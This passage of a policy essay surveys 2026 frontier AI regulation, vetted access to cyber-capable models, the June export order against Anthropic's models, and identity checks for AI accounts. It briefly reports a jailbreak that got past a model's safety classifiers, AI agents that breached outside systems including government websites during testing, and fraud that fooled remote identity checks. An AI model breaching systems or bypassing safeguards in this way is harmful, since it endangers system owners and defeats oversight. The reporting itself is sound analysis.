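For much of 2026 it was uncertain whether the state laws would survive. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law it targeted. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) had called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that its override of state laws made it worse than nothing. By December the opposition to such an override had largely won, at least on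 paper, since none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws.

The European Union's AI Act combines four of the five instruments and leaves out licensing. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Act does not require these developers to verify users' identities.

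At the federal level in the United States, the president has so far acted faster than Congress. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that IAPP describes as a pivot towards oversight of the most powerful models, at least where they affect national security. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump on September 29, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

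An accord can be signed quickly, and a company that breaks it owes no fixed penalty. But a government that buys AI and controls exports can penalise the company in other ways, so "voluntary" may understate the pressure to comply. The weakness of an accord is that outsiders cannot easily tell what a company has to do or challenge a decision. A court can also act without an AI statute. Lau and colleagues mention Florida's attempt to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

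### Choosing which developers to cover

Each of these laws and bills needs a threshold to avoid requiring audits of every student who trains a small model. Legislators have mainly based thresholds on training compute and money. Tested capability is the obvious alternative.

Training compute is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as dangerous. Its main flaw is that training methods become more efficient. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today is above the American threshold, but in two years an equally capable one would take 5 × 10²⁵ and fall below it. FRONTIER would make this worse, because the regulator would have to take efficiency into account when reviewing the threshold but could only raise it.

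Measuring compute can also miss dangerous models for other reasons. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model's count leaves out the compute used to produce the large one. Some models do better when they spend longer on each question, but the count covers only training. FRONTIER also applies only to general-purpose models, so a specialised tool for designing viruses would fall outside it whatever its size. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he similarly argued that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

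Spending and revenue thresholds spare small companies, but they measure a company's business and reveal little about its models. FRONTIER's large tier requires both $1 billion of development spending and more than $50 million of revenue, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and sells nothing would not have to register, publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the value of one start-up, SSI, at $32 billion. If SSI's revenue is below the limit, the bill's heavier duties would not apply to it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the more lenient June draft applied the $50 million revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers, who face no revenue test under the state laws. The July text removed the test from the lowest tier.

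FRONTIER's money test counts spending on security and evaluation as development spending, so a company near the threshold could cross it by spending more on safety. The effect is probably small, since few companies would cut their security budget to avoid an audit, but a drafter could easily remove it.

Tested capability comes closest to what legislators care about. If a model can help an amateur build a weapon, its cost matters little. But someone has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it, and a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason not to test very hard. The law therefore needs a simpler measure to determine who tests. The EU uses compute as a first filter, then lets a developer argue that its model is not dangerous and lets the Commission designate smaller models that are. FRONTIER has a filter but no way to designate a small model. Each large developer covered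 by the filter sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, subject to minimum requirements from the regulator.

The EU's combination seems the best of these, but it depends on the Commission noticing a small, dangerous model, which is hardest when the developer is obscure or foreign.

### Whether approval should come first

The safety case for licensing is that acting after a model's release may be too late. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but someone may already have used it to steal data or design a weapon, and nobody can recall published weights. Developers also know their models, so they can show that a model is safe more easily than an official can show that it is dangerous.

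One reply is that release may be the wrong moment to require approval. Lau and colleagues report that in September AI companies disclosed new incidents in which agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. A licence needed only for release would not have prevented those breaches. SAFE provides for testing models before internal use, and FRONTIER extends verification and emergency orders to internal use. If anything, this reply supports checking models early rather than licensing releases alone.

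Critics of licensing also fear that it would entrench the largest companies. A big developer can pay lawyers and earn money from its existing models while it waits for approval, but a newcomer may run out of cash. Defenders answer that the thresholds exempt small firms. They are right about direct costs, since a company that has already spent $1 billion on development can afford an audit. Their answer is weaker on waiting time, because a delay hurts a new company with one model far more than an old one with ten.

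Large companies may also shape the rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. This is evidence of industry influence towards weaker rules, whereas the usual concern about entrenchment is that incumbents will ask for strict licences to keep rivals out. Both kinds of influence are reasons to be careful about who drafts the standards.

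The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of private verifiers, says the government should not simply fund its own testers because "the tests don’t exist yet." Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports FRONTIER on related grounds, arguing that the bill leaves technical standards out of the law, draws on industry specialists and lets them compete. But if nobody has good tests, private verifiers lack them too, and someone must still judge whether a verifier deserves its licence.

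Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest, because the developer chooses and hires them. FRONTIER would require them to be independent of the industry and would revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned of the problem. It would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which may attract more verifiers but removes one reason to be thorough. Government evaluators, as in SAFE, do not depend on the developer for business, though the companies they inspect can offer them better-paid jobs.

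None of this works without staff at the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for this, and the July text supports the criticism. It makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for writing the rules, licensing the verifiers and reviewing incident reports, but the only funding it provides is from registration fees, which may cover no more than the cost of running the registry. An underfunded regulator would do more damage under MONITOR, where its backlog would delay every new model, than under FRONTIER, where most models would be released anyway.

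Opponents of licensing object that it delays useful models. A model that helps attackers find flaws in software can also help defenders fix them, so every week of delay harms people who would have used it well. A regulator could reduce this harm by giving a small group of users early access, which would require identity checks.

The laws would also be slow to take effect. Hashim and colleagues regard timing as SAFE's biggest problem. Its emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. FRONTIER could take longer. The regulator would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the licensing of the first available verifier to hire one, and the verifier's first report could come six months later. Even without delays, the first report might arrive two years after the bill became law.

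## Limiting a model to approved people or nationalities

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took one afternoon to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, using an existing export law from 2018. AI companies also restrict who can use their models, mostly to limit their best hacking tools to people who defend computer systems.

### What a user has to prove

An eligibility rule can depend on purpose, profession, organisation, country of residence or nationality. The provider has to establish a different fact for each.

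| Basis | What the provider must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the user will do with the answers, and whether the owner of any system tested has agreed | A user can lie, or change plans after approval |
| Profession | That the person holds a particular post or qualification | Somebody has to confirm the post, and people change jobs |
| Organisation | That the account belongs to an approved body | The provider relies on that body to admit the right staff |
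| Country of residence | Where the person lives | A billing address is only a clue, and a VPN hides location |
| Nationality | Citizenship, and sometimes immigration status | Nothing in an ordinary account shows it |

Providers often check one person and trust that person to vouch for others. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for laboratories at academic or nonprofit institutions. The head of the laboratory has to qualify and, once verified, can add its other researchers.

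Residence is much easier to check than nationality. A French engineer who lives in Chicago may have an American address, an American bank card and an American employer. A provider could know all three without learning that she is French.

### Vetted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how many people depend on an applicant's software, not whether the applicant's staff are trustworthy.

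Anthropic has since widened access. Its Cyber Verification Program had let approved security teams use weaker models with fewer refusals, and in August the company said it would extend the programme to Mythos. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply through separate programmes. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

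OpenAI runs a similar scheme, now named Daybreak, with two tiers.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults, companies and governments | Businesses and other organisations |
| Typical work | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, checking repairs | Authorised test attacks and research into new flaws |
| What approval unlocks | Fewer refusals from some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals from more models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |

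OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. The key makes the account harder to steal, so its user is more likely to be the person OpenAI checked. For GPT-6 Cyber, which needs further approval, OpenAI also requires organisations to send API requests from network addresses on an approved list. Such a rule would have made the ShinyHunters affiliates' stolen API key much less useful to them.

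A company applies through an administrator, who may have to describe its security skills, the work it plans and the workspace it will use. OpenAI also considers how much the company could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Once OpenAI approves the company, the administrator chooses which employees or projects get access. The company may not resell access or build it into a product for customers, so the reseller in the clinic example would have broken the terms by offering Daybreak to the attacker.

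None of this evidence proves what a user intends to do. A security researcher with a genuine passport and a good job can still attack somebody else's network. OpenAI therefore limits approved users to systems they own or have permission to test, and keeps some safeguards in place after approval.

Individuals can lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse. They lose Daybreak approval if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key, and must then repeat the identity check. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed check or explain why it failed. The company once removed some individuals' access because of a technical error in its verification process, apologised, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

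Anthropic has withdrawn access from an organisation over its foreign connections. The White House said that Mythos had reached a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and threatened export controls. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that the entity was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had revoked its access and had not needed the threat to do so.

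### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and block them, and passes blocked requests to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer such restrictions.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

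At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had cut off all users, including Americans. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it did so because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

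The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access, according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

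### How using a model can count as an export

American export law treats some disclosures to foreigners inside the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law counts this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule prevents foreign employees from learning something that the company could not have sent to their home countries. It does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

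Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies that sold to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

The letter cited two powers. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second covers exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. It fits the order poorly, because the order also applied to Canadians, Germans and everyone else without American citizenship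 or permanent residence.

A bigger legal difficulty is that someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote use. The House's vote suggests that the department does not already have that power.

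One of the Commerce Department's two possible replies is that access to an American model may gradually transfer its technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export, because the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of a program that computers run, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

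The other reply, in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item. That could cover working attack code but not a recipe or a cover letter, yet Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

The order therefore looks legally weak, though not baseless. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The Remote Access Security Act could settle whether export controls cover remote use, but a provider would still have to find out which users were foreign.

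### Whether the danger justified it

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein presents alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could unlock a cyber weapon, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and it acted reluctantly when Anthropic refused. One official told Axios that a model as capable as Mythos had to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences.

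S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it rested on the department's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said the law did not require such a review for this kind of letter.

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and says it had explicit approval to release the model. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through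 a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could also find the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had written code to exploit only one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line".

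These tests show that the examples in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but they do not settle whether the same jailbreak could have drawn something worse out of Fable 5. To find out, the blogger thezvi proposed in *The Once And Future Fable #3* testing whether anyone could use Fable 5 and the jailbreak to exploit unpatched software that only Mythos had managed to exploit. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the company had an obvious interest in that answer.

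Later events give each side some support. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, so there was something it could fix. It also concedes that the classifier refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes Fable 5 less useful to defenders. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models, so critics suspected it was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. A White House official denied any connection. On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the jailbreak, but the government's broader fear of what malicious users could do with Mythos was reasonable.

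### Whether a narrower order would have worked

A provider that doesn't know its users' nationalities can't apply a nationality rule to only some of them, so Anthropic could either break the order or cut off everyone. The government or the company might have tried to avoid that choice in several ways, but not all of them would have helped.

Barring fewer nationalities would have excluded fewer people, but it would not have made those people easier to identify. If one user in a hundred were Chinese or Russian, Anthropic would still have had to check the nationality of all hundred.

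Anthropic was already blocking its models in adversary countries, so a rule based on location would have been easy to apply but would have added little protection. It would also have missed a foreign agent working in the United States or using a VPN.

Approving named organisations worked better than limiting access by nationality. The June 26 letter allowed foreign employees of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, so nobody had to separate staff by nationality. Officials can vet a hundred organisations in two weeks, but it would be hard to do the same for Fable 5, a product for hundreds of millions of people.

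If Anthropic had asked personal subscribers for their nationality when they signed up, and checked the answers, it could have left many Americans connected. A passport alone would not have been enough to identify foreign persons, because the rule does not count a permanent resident with a French passport as one.

Records of account holders would have been much less useful for business customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees may reach a model indirectly, through an office tool or an agent that sends it requests. The provider sees the company's account, but only the company knows who is using the model. Such records were not enough even for Mythos 5, where Anthropic had chosen each partner itself but still had to switch the model off for all of them.

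A month's notice might have solved part of this problem, because Anthropic could have asked business customers to certify that only Americans and permanent residents would use the models. Some certifications would have been wrong, but American hospitals and banks with suitable controls could have kept using the models.

Officials may also have wanted the worldwide shutdown. Hours before sending the letter, they had asked Anthropic to take the models down, and export law may have been the quickest tool available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that cutting everyone off may have served a political purpose for Anthropic too. If so, the episode is weak evidence of how well a carefully prepared nationality rule would work, since neither side tried to make one work.

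Even a well-prepared rule would greatly reduce users' privacy. A provider would have to make Americans prove that they are American to exclude foreigners. It would then hold the citizenship or immigration status of every user, including the majority whom the rule isn't meant to exclude.

### Who is left out

Vetting by organisation puts independent researchers at a disadvantage. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, but with a few exceptions they cannot apply for Red. A freelance researcher therefore has weaker tools than an equally skilled employee of an approved company. Anthropic likewise offers Mythos to vetted organisations.

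Small firms can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes, but Glasswing's criterion favours companies with very many users. The criterion could also include a small volunteer project whose code is used in many other products. Such projects often have no security team to apply for them, and Anthropic has started offering grants to help widely used ones fix their flaws.

People in poorer countries face more basic obstacles. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and a paid plan and a hardware key cost more relative to local wages. National restrictions can also exclude richer allies. The June order shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

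Foreign customers who are cut off overnight have a reason to look elsewhere. In India, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that countries need AI of their own. Christakis (2026) replied in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read a security measure as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He may be right about the motive, but a business that has lost a tool still needs a replacement.

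William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, makes a similar point in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*. He recalls that strict American controls on satellites, encryption and other products encouraged buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop their own versions. Anthropic's tests suggest that customers could easily switch models for routine security work, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was among those that found the same flaws as Fable 5.

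Vetting also gives a few companies power over their customers' competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Those partners cannot be anonymous to the government, even if they have done nothing to attract its attention.

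The best argument for vetting is that it gives defenders a head start. If the makers of important software can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model, people who never qualify for access also benefit. The clinic from the earlier example would not get into Glasswing, but the supplier of its booking software might. The argument is strongest in the first few months after a model appears. It weakens as rival models catch up, because attackers can then use those models while the clinic's own technicians still cannot get the best tool to defend it.

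## Checking the identity of account holders

A provider can vet a hundred organisations by hand, but it needs an automatic check for millions of account holders. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some users to photograph an identity document and their own face, much as online banks do.

### How a remote check works

The user first photographs a document, and software reads the name, date of birth and document number from the picture. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not photocopies, screenshots or digital licences.

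Software then tests whether the document is genuine by comparing its layout, typeface and security features with those of real documents from the same country and looking for signs of editing. It can also verify the check digits in the printed code at the bottom of a passport, which are calculated from the other characters. This catches a forger who changes a date of birth and leaves the old digit in place, but anyone can calculate the correct digit. The chip in a modern passport is much harder to fake because it carries the issuing government's digital signature, but neither company's instructions mention reading the chip.

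Next, the software compares the user's selfie with the photo on the document. It turns each face into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and accepts the user if the similarity is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users, such as people whose passport photo is nine years old.

An impostor could hold a photo of the document's owner up to the camera, so many checks also test for a live person. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* describes a ChatGPT prompt from June 2026 that asked for an identity document and a live video of the user turning their head and blinking, which a printed photo can't do. The test is weaker against software that replaces the camera's picture with a generated video.

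A duplicate search looks for other accounts that the same person has verified. It might have exposed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account if OpenAI had checked the user's identity on both accounts. Comparing document numbers is easy, but a person may have several documents. Comparing faces avoids that problem, but more comparisons produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, a new user compared with 100 million stored faces would match about 100 strangers on average. If the provider compared new users only with 10,000 banned users, about one in a hundred would produce a false match.

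Finally, the company has to decide what to store. If it keeps the images, it can look at them again when a user appeals, but hackers may steal them. If it deletes them quickly, it can still keep the document number for the duplicate search.

A user who passes an identity check has shown that, on the day of the check, a live person resembling the photo on a plausible document controlled the account. The check does not establish who will use the account afterwards, or where the person checked lives, whom they work for or what they intend to do.

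### Errors, forgeries and generated faces

Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial services on 3,991 people in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics*. One service wrongly refused about 10.5% of genuine users, with no clear difference between demographic groups. Another refused Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. Some of the people refused would probably have passed on a second attempt. Anthropic gives users several tries and says that better lighting or a different document fixes most failures.

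Forged documents have also passed these checks. 404 Media reported in *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs* (2024) that a website called OnlyFake was selling pictures of fake identity documents for $15. The reporter used one to pass the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The pictures showed what looked like a physical card lying on a table or carpet, so a rule against screenshots would not have stopped them.

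CNN's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call with deepfake 'chief financial officer'* (2024) also describes a separate case in Hong Kong in which, according to the police, criminals used eight stolen identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts. On at least 20 occasions, they fooled face recognition with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of the cards' owners. The cards were genuine, so a test for forged documents would not have exposed the fraud. The owners had reported them lost, so checking a list of lost cards might have worked better.

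These cases show that fraud is possible and fairly cheap, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody knows how many other forgeries failed or escaped notice. The cases are also at least two years old. Generated images have improved greatly since then, and companies have had time to improve their detectors.

### Checking everyone or only some users

When nearly all users are innocent, even an identity check with a small error rate can block far more innocent users than malicious ones. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are malicious. Its identity check stops 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. If the provider checks everybody, it stops 9,000 malicious accounts and refuses about a million innocent users.

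Now suppose it checks only accounts that make high-risk requests, such as asking for working attack code. There are 200,000 such accounts, including 8,000 of the malicious ones, and the check is as accurate as before.

| | Check every account | Check only high-risk requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 100,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Malicious accounts among them | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Malicious accounts stopped | 9,000 | 7,200 |
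| Innocent users refused | 999,900 | 1,920 |
| Innocent users refused per malicious account stopped | 111 | 0.27 |

The narrower check stops 1,800 fewer malicious accounts, but it also refuses 998,000 fewer innocent users and requires the provider to collect almost 100 million fewer identity documents. A reviewer who could handle 60 appeals a day would need about 70 years to get through a million appeals, but only 32 working days to get through 1,920.

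Checking identity only when a user makes dangerous requests depends on the provider recognising those requests. An attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces may never have to show an identity document. The provider must also read or scan requests to choose whom to check, so users lose some privacy even if they are never asked for a document.

The 90% in this example is generous, because the software examines a document and a face and would normally accept a malicious user with a genuine passport. Many of the malicious users it stopped would have given up when asked for a selfie, and some innocent users would give up too. If the check refused 10% of innocent users, as one service in the 2024 study did, checking everyone would turn away ten million of them.

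### Whom OpenAI and Anthropic check

Both companies check only some users. OpenAI began with developers in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organisations had to provide a person's government ID to unlock advanced models, and that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now says that a person can verify only one account or organisation, and may lose access by trying to verify several. OpenAI may also ask for an organisation's registration documents and its intended use of the models.

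The consultancy Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, suggested several likely reasons for the rule, including keeping out developers from hostile countries, preventing theft of OpenAI's technology, and linking harmful requests that get past the safeguards to a real person.

For ordinary ChatGPT users, the main check concerns age. In *Our approach to age prediction*, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that software would estimate whether a user was under 18 from the stated age, the age of the account and patterns of use. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation among the signals. If the software wrongly classifies an adult as under 18, the adult can correct the mistake with a selfie or an ID, depending on the country. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, handles the images and tells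 OpenAI the user's date of birth or estimated age. OpenAI never receives the document, so this check does not attach a name to the account.

According to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI sometimes asks users for government ID to make sure they are eligible, and it allows no exceptions.

Anthropic also uses Persona, and may ask for an ID and a selfie when someone wants certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or for safety and legal reasons. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users it will check. If there are signs that a user is under 18, another company, Yoti, does a separate age check, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*.

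| Check | Whom the company asks | What happens to the images | If the user does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, organisations | Developers who want certain models or features | OpenAI's instructions give no retention period | Existing access continues, and staff cannot overrule the result |
| OpenAI, age | Users who seem to be under 18 | Persona deletes them within 7 days | The account stays open with protections for teenagers |
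| Anthropic, identity | Some users, for the reasons above | Persona holds them for a period that Anthropic sets but does not state in its instructions | The user can retry or ask for help |
| Anthropic, age | Users who seem to be under 18 | Yoti carries out the check | The account stays disabled |

Anthropic added these checks to a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* lists the data the policy covers: the ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the face, a template of the face's geometry, and the result of the check. Anthropic says it does not train models on the images or copy them to its own systems, although its staff can view them through Persona, for example to review an appeal. Persona may use the images to improve its fraud prevention.

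PPC Land also quotes a lawyer, Tanya Chib, who objects that the policy calls verification a choice but doesn't explain what happens to someone who declines. European law treats consent as valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it, and a user who loses access for refusing has little choice.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* explains that the new policy applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Business plans and the developer platform have their own terms. The policy therefore misses a large part of the problem, because anyone who wants to run thousands of automated requests is likely to use the developer platform.

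Users can find mistakes hard to correct. On OpenAI's forum, a developer called ryanlldridge wrote that he had photographed an ID on a screen, not knowing that OpenAI required the physical card. OpenAI rejected the attempt, and he could not start another on the site.

Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals for all violations, not just failed identity checks. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For the first half of 2026, The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) cites company figures of 11.4 million bans, about 398,000 appeals and 42,000 restored accounts. That is about one account restored for every ten appeals. The share of wrongful bans could be higher or lower than one in ten, since fewer than 4% of banned users appealed and some of those who did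 had presumably broken the rules.

### Accounts suspended after a Russian passport check

In October 2026, Russian citizens reported that Anthropic had suspended their accounts immediately after they uploaded a passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a paying subscriber who said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. One published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said it had found many signs of a policy violation but did not specify the violation.

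Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its report. Anthropic's list of supported countries leaves out Russia but doesn't mention citizenship. Its help page on identity checks gives several reasons for a ban after verification, including opening an account from an unsupported location. A Russian passport might prompt the company to recheck where an account was opened, but that would explain the New Zealand case only if the man had opened his account from an unsupported location.

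The treatment of Chinese citizens is also evidence against a simple nationality rule. China is not on the list of supported countries either, yet some users passed with Chinese passports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that others lost their accounts. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone had caused the suspensions. There are enough reports to suggest that a Russian passport increases the risk of a ban, but they come from people who lost their accounts, and Russians who passed had little reason to post about it.

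Anthropic's rules, updated on November 12, also exclude foreign companies controlled from unsupported regions. Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies who work abroad, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that this rule dated from the previous year. A passport is poor evidence for enforcing these rules because it doesn't show where somebody lives now or who employs them.

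Ivan Kopylov of the Russian AI company MWS AI estimated that fewer than 5% of the users in Russia whom Anthropic asked for documents had passed the check, and that about nine in ten active accounts there had faced some restriction. Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026) says that these estimates draw on social media posts, a survey of paying subscribers and information from people in the industry, so they are rough. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so refusing someone who lives there is the intended result, and the estimates don't measure how often the check wrongly refuses people. The New Zealand subscriber's refusal was wrongful, if his story is accurate.

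### Real-name duties in China

American providers largely choose whose identity to check, while Chinese law requires providers to verify their users. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that offer internet access, phone service, messaging or online publishing to obtain each user's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who withholds it. Rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, extend this duty to services that generate or alter text, images, sound and video, and prohibit them from letting unverified users publish.

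A Chinese user can often satisfy this duty with a phone number. Phone companies must check identity before they sell a SIM card, so the number is already linked to a person, and the AI company does not need a passport or a selfie. This makes checking everyone much cheaper, but it has the same weakness as Mexico's SIM register, since the number may be in someone else's name.

Other users may still see only an account holder's nickname after an identity check, as they did on most sites under South Korea's real-name rule. Since July 2025, Chinese users have been able to sign up for a government service that confirms their identity to a website without giving it their name, but the state can still connect the account to a person. When a Claude user passes a check, Persona and Anthropic know who the user is, and the authorities can find out through a valid legal demand.

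### Borrowed and resold accounts

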